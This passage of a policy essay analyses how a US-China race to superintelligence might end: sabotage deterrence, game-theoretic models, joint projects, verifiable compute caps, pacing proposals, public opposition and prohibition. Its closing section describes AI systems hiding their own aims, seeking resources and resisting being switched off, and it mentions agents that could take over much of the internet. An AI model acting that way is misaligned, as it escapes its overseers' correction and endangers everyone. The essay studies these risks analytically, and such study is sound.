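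A recursion may be harder to recognise than hoped. OpenAI's agents already finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and a Chinese official watching that share rise would have to decide whether to act at 60%, 80% or 95%. OpenAI chose to publish this figure, which a secret project would not do.

Critics also doubt that governments would carry out the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) were among the first to raise such objections, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr returns to them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr also fears that if each country watched the other for signs of a breakthrough, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

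Rehman and colleagues also noticed that a country loses about as much by stopping a project as by having a rival sabotage it, because it loses the project either way. Suppose a finished project is worth 100, costs 20 to build, and has a 60% chance of falling to sabotage. On average the country gets back 40 for the 20 it spends, so it gains 20 by going ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country would also have to pay for protection and would reveal hostile intentions, which could bring a stronger response. These added losses would have to exceed 20 to make going ahead a bad choice. To deter a determined rival, the threat must therefore go beyond the project itself, which raises the risk of war.

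A related problem, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that if companies learned to protect their projects from sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of escalation, with or without MAIM. That is partly right, since a frightened nuclear power might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

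Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps and estimates how likely each is if the previous one holds:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks on American AI projects delay them by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

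Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25% that the threat of sabotage substantially slows AI. The estimates are personal guesses, but they show how an argument can be doubtful even when each step is more likely than not. Hendrycks and colleagues went too far when they wrote that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

### A few weeks' warning

Imagine two countries with equal AI and equal nuclear forces. On the same morning, each one's intelligence service reports a 30% chance that the other is a few weeks from a large jump in AI. Each government can wait or immediately sabotage the other's project.

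Suppose a country would lose 100 if dominated and 40 if attacked first. It would lose 20 by attacking, mostly because of the risk of war, but attacking would remove both other dangers. Each government suspects that the other has received a similar report, and puts the chance of being attacked at 25%. The table compares a world where half of such jumps would let a country dominate its rival with one where only a tenth would.

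| Expected cost (invented figures) | Half of jumps are decisive | A tenth of jumps are decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting: the rival jumps ahead and dominates | 15 | 3 |
| Waiting: the rival attacks first | 10 | 10 |
| Waiting, total | 25 | 13 |
| Attacking now | 20 | 20 |

When half of jumps are decisive, fear of the jump alone does not justify an attack, because 15 is less than 20. Each government attacks because it also fears that the other will attack. Both may attack even though neither project was close to a breakthrough.

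When only a tenth of jumps are decisive, both governments should wait. Each can work out that the other has less reason to attack, so the 25% should fall too. Waiting makes sense here because each country is better able to survive its rival's success, even though the intelligence reports are as alarming and uncertain as before.

Formal models also disagree about what rational governments would do. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, cooperation gives the United States and China the highest economic growth, but each still does better by choosing sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue instead that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Such models can give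 either answer, depending on how much a country expects to lose by waiting.

Exercises with human players suggest that beliefs about the race strongly affect how aggressively governments act. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a simulation game in which governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the US government to cut short its normal procedures. Real leaders might be more careful than players, who do not face the consequences of a war.

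In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed would help. Kreps thinks the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before AGI, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because companies and countries cut corners. In the thought experiment, openness would help by correcting false reports, but speed would leave less time to check them.

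Mazarr wrote that Chinese experts did not expect a sudden and profound strategic disadvantage. That view may be changing. According to *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026), China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure.

### How much AI is enough?

Nuclear parity depended on a sufficient level of force that would survive an attack. Furman's car example suggests that countries may also reach a sufficient level of AI for ordinary economic uses. Cybersecurity has no fixed sufficient level, because the defence a country needs depends on how good its attackers are.

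A country might rely mainly on something other than AI, such as nuclear weapons, to prevent conquest. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, partly because the defender could use decoys. If he is right, the weaker country needs only enough AI to protect its nuclear forces and essential services. This resembles the French and British approach to Russia, and it is the most promising basis for parity in AI. However, the weaker country would need better AI as the stronger country's AI improved.

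AI capability is harder to count than warheads. Hendrycks and colleagues favour counting chips, which are physical objects, and cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train models and their scores on standard tests. But Chinese companies have stayed less than a year behind with about a seventh of the computing power. Better algorithms get more capability from the same chips, so chip counts can mislead, as launcher counts did once missiles carried several warheads. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the collection, add that civilian and military AI are often identical in function. To tell them apart, rivals would have to look into each other's economic and military secrets.

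MAIM's greatest weakness is that a country's ability to respond to a rival's AI project may not survive. MAIM depends on AI projects that an attacker can destroy, unlike the weapons behind nuclear deterrence. Mazarr argues that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then block the attack. The rival would lose the ability to respond when it most needed it. MAIM would also require Americans to leave their best AI projects open to Chinese sabotage, which few are likely to accept. Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect finished models from terrorists, but security that stops a terrorist group while letting in a foreign intelligence agency would be difficult to build.

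Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, both governments would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States prepare to survive a rival's advance, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

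These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether to protect AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think a heavily fortified project would look like preparation for a breakaway, and they have a point. Governments could avoid much of the dispute by first protecting hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems, since this threatens nobody. However, a better-protected power grid also protects the data centres it supplies.

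Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving in many small, uneven steps, so that no country gets a single chance to dominate. The small gap between American and Chinese models supports this assumption. The recent speed-up in AI research is a reason for caution, though it has not yet produced the leap that Hendrycks and Khoja fear. Resilience would be useful whether progress is gradual or sudden, but the threat of sabotage has a clear purpose only if a sudden leap is possible.

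### Two holders or many

The strongest reason to want parity is that it stops any one government from dominating the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a country with sole control of superintelligence could impose its will on the world, and that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime permanent. A rival of similar strength would limit what such a government could do abroad, but would not protect that government's own citizens. Smaller countries could also still suffer if the two powers made deals at their expense.

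Parity also means that more people have dangerous capabilities. Fearon worries less about a war between great powers than about AGI helping individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. If each holder of such a system had a 2% chance per year of letting it escape or fall into the wrong hands, the yearly chance of at least one failure would be about 4% with two holders and 18% with ten. These figures assume that failures are independent, but a rival that stole or copied a flawed system would copy its flaws too, so both systems could fail in the same way.

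Delaney thinks the choice between accepting parity and letting the United States race ahead depends on judgements about how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be. Someone who considers safe superintelligence almost impossible without a long delay might accept a serious risk of conflict to get that delay, but someone who fears nuclear war more would not.

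Domination and the dangers of wider access are easier to avoid together if only a few governments hold the most capable systems. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine deterrence with strict controls to keep chips and models away from terrorists. But Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, and Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see this as a way to gain influence abroad. If the companies keep doing this and China catches up with the United States, much of the world will get comparable models too.

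## Could an AI race end in a joint project or agreed limits?

At parity, the United States and China would each go on building AI and worrying about what the other might build next. They could instead build the most powerful systems in a joint project, or keep separate programmes and agree on how far or how fast each may go. People often propose the two ideas together, but a joint project requires rivals to share their best technology, while agreed limits only require them to let someone check what they are doing with it.

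### A laboratory or a company

The usual model for a shared AI laboratory is CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public.

The rule on publishing is hard to apply to AI, because anyone who obtains a trained model's file can run it. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" therefore differ widely. Some describe an open laboratory for academic or safety research, which would be useful but would not end a race, since companies would keep building frontier systems. Others describe a closed laboratory, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium that Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop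 advanced AI, and its members would ban all other such work.

The other model is Intelsat, which built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Eleven countries set it up in 1964. Members voted in proportion to what they had invested, so Comsat, the American company that managed the satellites, began with about 61% of the votes. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the system and capped its vote at 40%. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that Intelsat deserves more attention as a model for AGI, because people would probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

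| | Shared laboratory, like CERN | International company, like Intelsat |
|---|---|---|
| Members | States that pay and accept the rules | A leading country and its allies, with others joining later |
| Votes | One for each state | By investment or use, perhaps with a cap |
| Money | Contributions from governments | Investment, repaid from sales |
| Trained models | The laboratory publishes them or keeps them on its own computers | The company owns them and sells access |

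Neither CERN nor Intelsat brought the superpowers together while they were competing. The Soviet Union exchanged scientists with CERN but never joined it. It helped set up a rival to Intelsat in 1971 and joined Intelsat only in 1991. An Intelsat for AI would probably also start as an American-led coalition, much like the entente Dario Amodei has proposed.

Voting would be the first difficulty if China did join. If votes were allocated by computing power, the United States, with about 72% of the total, could decide everything alone. If no country could hold more than 40% of the votes and the rest were divided in proportion to computing power, China's share would rise from 10% to about 21%, still too small to block a two-thirds majority. One vote for each state would be worse for both countries, since a group of small states could outvote them. China and the United States would probably each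 insist on a veto, and either could then stop the project from releasing a model or from withdrawing a dangerous one.

The partners would also have to decide who holds the trained models. They could encrypt a model and divide the key so that no country can unlock it alone. For example, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the edge of a graph, with each country given one point on the line. A single point fits every possible key, but any two countries could combine their points to draw the line and find the key. This protects a stored model, but to use the model, the project must decrypt it on computers in some country, whose government could send soldiers to take the building.

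### Secrecy, power and shared mistakes

Rivals have good reason not to do AI research together, because almost any of it might help the other side. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that even safety research can make models more capable. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer. This made models both safer and much more useful. Joint work could also expose military secrets or let one partner hide a back door in shared software.

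Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals choose carefully what they cooperate on. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental explosion, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the bombs. Bucknall and colleagues think research on how to verify AI agreements may be suitable for cooperation for similar reasons. This supports cooperation on safety, but it also implies that joint development of the models themselves is the worst place to start, because nearly everything involved is sensitive.

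A single project would also concentrate power, because no rival would be strong enough to resist whoever controlled it. Dividing keys and votes among the members would give them some protection from each other, but would do little for countries outside the project or for citizens whose governments all agreed to use the system against them.

A joint project also risks everyone making the same mistake. Two separate programmes may share some flaws, but one may notice a problem the other has missed, whereas every copy of a single project's model has the same faults. Supporters can reply that a project without competitors has no reason to rush, and could pay separate teams to build and test different systems. But this depends on the race really having ended, because if China and the United States suspected each other of running secret programmes, they would push the joint project to hurry too.

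### What a limit could cap

Under an agreed limit, each country keeps its own models, so nobody has to decide who owns them. The rivals have to choose what to cap, and each option has different weaknesses.

| What to cap | How to check | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training a model | Records of chip sales, satellite images, inspections, logs kept by the chips | Hidden data centres, better algorithms |
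| Computing power for AI research | Inspectors sample what data centres are running | Disguising research as work for customers |
| Speed, for example by a wait before a new model may help build the next | Evaluators inside companies, records of which models researchers used | Calling a large improvement a small one |
| Kinds of research, such as AI building its successor without people | Evaluators, whistleblowers, spot checks | Doing forbidden research with the same staff and chips as permitted research |

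Large training runs are the easiest to find. In 2023 the American government ordered companies to report any run of more than 10²⁶ operations, though President Trump has since revoked the order. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and companies typically get perhaps 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips. With cooling, they would use around 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. A data center that large is hard to hide, but if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cheat could get the same result two years later with about 3,200 chips, so any cap on computation would have to keep falling.

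Inspectors could check a random sample of a country's declared chips instead of watching all of them. If a government diverted 1% of those chips to a forbidden training run, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip. Inspectors would also need a way to tell what a chip had been doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips could occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The company would later show inspectors how it had trained the model, and they could repeat small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched.

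These checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. Limits on research are even harder to verify, because an experiment that improves a model can look like ordinary programming, so many people who want such limits also want outsiders working inside the companies.

### A bargain between leader and laggard

A country that is behind has little reason to accept a limit that keeps it there. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology and the leader shares its discoveries in other areas in return. The paper compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries give up nuclear weapons and get help with nuclear power. About 40 countries could make nuclear weapons but only nine have done so, although alliances and other pressures also helped keep the number down.

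In the model, two countries do research over many periods without knowing how long success will take. Each discovery brings benefits but may cause an accident that harms both countries. The first country to reach a major milestone, such as AI that transforms the economy and the balance of power, receives a large prize, and the other suffers a loss.

A pact in which the leader shares knowledge and the laggard stops racing needs no outside enforcer. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard goes back to racing, and if the laggard cheats, the leader stops sharing. Paying the laggard to stop would not work as well. After a single large payment, the laggard could keep the money and continue racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop once it was too far ahead to be caught, and the laggard, expecting this, would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps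 the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

The size of the gap matters for the same reason. Stafford and Trager find that when the prize is large, a pact may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A much simpler calculation with invented numbers gives the same pattern. Suppose the prize is worth 100, racing costs the laggard 10, the shared discoveries are worth 25 to the laggard, and sharing them costs the leader 15.

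| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's expected gain from racing | Laggard's gain from the pact | Leader's expected loss if the laggard races | Leader's cost of the pact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2 | 25 | 12 | 15 | Race: the leader will not pay |
| 25% | 15 | 25 | 25 | 15 | Pact |
| 45% | 35 | 25 | 45 | 15 | Race: the laggard will not stop |

When the everyday benefits of research are small, a leader may be able to offer less and still discourage a rival that is far behind. But AI already earns a lot of money, so the case with a large prize fits it better.

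The pact can also survive some uncertainty about cheating, because a leader that hides a discovery usually has to keep it out of its products and so earns nothing from it. This protection is weaker now that a company can use an unreleased AI model to speed up its own research. The theoretical model of the pact also leaves out how to measure a fair share in practice. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

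China is probably close enough behind the United States that Washington would want a deal, but it may be so close that it would refuse one. The United States would also struggle to find something to share that would not help China race. China would most welcome advanced chips, but a data centre that discovers medicines can also train a frontier model. Sharing nuclear power poses a milder version of this problem, and some critics think civilian help has spread weapons technology. Finally, China could no longer threaten to resume racing once the United States reached AGI, so a Chinese government that signed a deal would still need to know what the United States would do with its AGI.

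### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but have not agreed to limit how powerful it may become. After President Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

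Such a channel could still be valuable in a crisis. If, for example, each country suspected the other of being weeks from a breakthrough, a quick explanation might prevent an attack. The channel would not help if a government disbelieved the explanation, since the agreement gives neither side a way to check it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. The new agreement would be hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look the same from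 outside as one that does not.

*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (BigGo Finance, 2026) also reports that the leaders agreed on minimum safety rules, but doesn't describe them. Bessent's account mentions only the military promise and unspecified safeguards. At the same gathering, Trump said he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

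The two countries still disagreed over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new restrictions would test relations between the countries. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

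### Pacing the frontier

The most detailed plan for agreed limits in 2026 came from Amodei's two essays on pacing the frontier. In the first, published on 12 September, he argued for slowing down because of the recent speed-up in AI research and the attack by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two would now be very useful, whereas a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

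His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Banks already have government supervisors who work in their offices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need help from governments, since some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.
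3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian countries that both sides can verify.

Anthropic committed to the first step straight away. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, all endorsed the general idea within nine hours. OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators and promised to support international rules on when development should slow or stop. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). David Sacks, who had by then left the White House, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know they only wanted favourable regulation.

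Amodei partly met that challenge on 30 November. His second essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit speed. One limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. It had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and the quality of its alignment work, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

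The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
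| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because research continued in the meantime, though the project thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the voluntary offer absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Anthropic's voluntary steps are better seen as practice for a limit than as a limit, since the company set them itself and can drop them.

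### Would pacing help China?

Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. The longer waiting period would use up a good part of a lead of four to nine months, and at the high end of Lifland's estimates it could use up all of a four-month lead. The lead would probably shrink by less than this, because Chinese companies that copy American models would slow down too.

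*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes a different objection. People downloaded Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, three billion times in six months. American companies could not easily compete with it if they had to be able to withdraw every model after release, because nobody can recall a file that others have copied. This is a sound objection to rules that cover all models, but it is weaker against a limit on the most capable ones, which would still let American companies give away models as good as Qwen.

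According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's answer is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. These include the tighter export controls Amodei called for in September (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Commerce Department introduced some of these controls in November.

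But these measures make the third step harder. When a reporter asked about the first essay, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan (2026), *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The state newspaper Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)). Both have an interest in opposing export controls, but China would also have reason to distrust the offer. Stafford and Trager's pact gives the laggard something in return for giving up the race, whereas Amodei's plan would have China accept limits while the United States continued to restrict its access to chips. Washington could offer to relax the restrictions in return for inspections, but Amodei wants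 to keep them.

Lifland thinks the approach relies too little on China. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, which an American lead of several months cannot provide. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research and go as slowly as they could without losing. The strength of this plan depends on how much time safety needs. If one more year is enough, as Amodei hopes, Washington could gain only part of it alone.

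### Would a limit last if breaking it paid?

A limit on AI would be unusually tempting to break, since a side that cheated might gain more than it would by secretly building a few extra missiles. The limit could still last if the other side would find out in time to respond. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project needs a year to gain an overwhelming advantage, they have a 93% chance of discovering it before then. If AI is doing the research and the project needs only three months, the chance falls to 49%, even though the inspections are just as good. A limit on AI that builds its own successors would therefore make every other limit easier to enforce, and it would have to be in place before such systems exist.

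Rivals who agreed to a written limit might not recognise a violation, and the tools for checking are unfinished. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. It argues that such tools would let the US and China slow down without naively trusting each other.

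Verification can replace much of the trust that rivals lack, but only if they let inspectors in. Soviet leaders refused inspections for biological weapons in 1972 but accepted them for medium-range missiles in 1987. The following year, in the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out their methods. American and Chinese scientists could similarly try out verification methods at a data centre that contained nothing secret. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other two countries.

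A joint project would need much more trust than an agreed limit. If a country found its rival breaking a limit, it would still have its own laboratories and models and could start racing again. A country that had closed its laboratories to join a shared project would have much less to fall back on if the host seized the computers. Rivals could keep their own programmes as insurance, as ITER's members do in fusion, but then the race could continue alongside the project. The space station avoided the risk of seizure because each partner's section depended on the other's, whereas anyone who copies a finished AI model can run it without the partners who helped to train it.

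## Endings that no country wins: abandonment and loss of control

An AI race could end in two ways in which nobody wins. People could abandon frontier AI, or at least the attempt to build superintelligence. Or developers could lose control, meaning that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people can no longer correct. The other possible endings would leave at least one government in charge of the technology.

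### If investors withdraw

Frontier AI companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in three months, twelve times as much as a year earlier, and about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to its November share prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

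At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year. If the $895 billion falls due evenly over ten years, the company would owe about $90 billion a year, a third more than its present revenue. Another doubling of revenue would cover that and leave some for other costs. But revenue growth slowed from 144% in the previous quarter to 47% in the latest, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

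Investors were still funding AI companies in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and Anthropic $65 billion in May. But Fortune (2026) mentions a report that OpenAI had missed some internal revenue and user targets, though its finance chief spoke of a "vertical wall of demand".

If investors lost faith in AI companies, the companies would probably cut the training of new models first, because they could keep selling existing ones. If data centre owners went bankrupt, their creditors would rent out the data centres cheaply. A crash could therefore delay frontier AI by years, but it is unlikely to end its development. The United States would slow the most, since American companies have invested the most. The US or Chinese government could also pay for the work itself if it still thought the race mattered.

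Supersonic airliners were easier to give up than AI would be because almost nobody wanted to buy them. AI companies already have paying customers who use their products at work. Concorde's builders also had to finish an aircraft before they learned whether it would sell. An AI company can keep selling its current model if the next one disappoints, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can still run it if its developer goes bankrupt.

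### If the public refuses

On 3 November 2026, people in ten American states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. All but one went against the industry, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres. One community in Wisconsin will hold a vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of the overall vote went against data centres and that citizens started more than half of the measures.

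A cap of 25 megawatts is low enough to matter for frontier AI, because a site at the cap using chips from 2022 would need more than five months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But the United States has tens of thousands of local governments, and a company that one town turns away can try the next. Unlike a supersonic airliner, which had to fly over the people it disturbed, a data centre can be built in another state or country and still serve the people who opposed it.

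The voters' objections were also about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution rather than superintelligence, and a company could meet some of them by paying more for its power or building further away. Opposition could still spread. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there after making the issue central to his campaign. A national ban would seriously slow the United States, but it would not apply to China's data centres or stop American companies from renting computers abroad.

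### If governments prohibit superintelligence

The best-known calls for a prohibition include little detail about how to enforce one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which mentions no inspectors or penalties, calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

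*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years and require licences for large training runs. Researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty in 2025 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, track AI chips and outlaw some research. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had already written in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

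In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) propose a milder approach in which satellites, outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips would reveal a superintelligence project. They think the prospect of a new arms race, and of the war it might bring, could be enough to deter governments from starting such a project.

These prohibitions differ in scope. MIRI's limit is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which American companies once had to report a training run. It would end the development of frontier AI but let people keep using existing models. Katzke and Futerman want to stop only superintelligence. They expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, because it would need the largest data centres and the economy would not yet depend on it. This looks doubtful in late 2026, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence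 train their commercial models in the same data centres, and those models also help with research on their successors. A ban that inspectors could enforce would probably have to cover frontier training in general.

A ban would also get harder to enforce over time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If only one country banned superintelligence, the ban would merely slow that country.

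AI's usefulness makes a narrow prohibition easier to accept than a broad one. The United States could drop its supersonic airliner in 1971 partly because it already had the 747. Similarly, a country that gave up superintelligence would keep the AI its businesses rely on, while giving up AI altogether would take a working tool away from millions of people.

### A technology that can act for itself

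Loss of control has no precedent in earlier technology races. Some technologies escaped their owners, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk, but they could not plan or deliberately evade people. Nuclear bombs have always needed people to launch them. Even the Soviet "dead hand", a system for ordering a nuclear launch if an attack had killed the leadership, followed rules set by its designers. An AI agent can make a plan, change it when someone interferes, and work with other agents. A sufficiently capable one could enter the contest itself, pursuing aims that neither government gave it.

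Governments might not recognise that they had lost control of an AI system, since a system with aims of its own would have reason to hide them. The loss might also be permanent. Because nobody wants this ending, the only question about how it could happen is which attempts to win the race could cause it by accident.

### Three risks of racing

Rendall, a scholar of international relations, and his two co-authors argue that racing to superintelligence exposes a country to three risks. A rival may overtake it, the race may cause a war, or people may lose control of AI altogether. The first two are familiar from past arms races.

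The danger of being overtaken counts against racing only if the race brings in a rival that would otherwise have stayed out. Without such a rival, it is a poor reason not to race, because a country that stands still is easier to overtake. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race could bring in China. They doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and think American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

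Rendall and colleagues expect a higher risk of war for several reasons. AI capability is hard to measure, so two governments may both believe they would win. One of them may not know that hackers have already broken into its systems. A government that feels it is falling behind may hand nuclear decisions to AI to save time. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would attack soon, because leaders tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. The danger of war therefore depends heavily on leaders coming to believe that a decisive lead is possible, whether or not it is.

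The argument that humans could lose control of AI starts from how developers train it. They reward a model for producing the results they want, but they know little about why it produces them. Different goals can lead to the same good behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. Almost any goal also gives a system a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve that goal. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems threaten human survival or that they do not.

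Racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for safety research, moves money away from it and encourages secrecy. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one goes ahead and decides for everyone.

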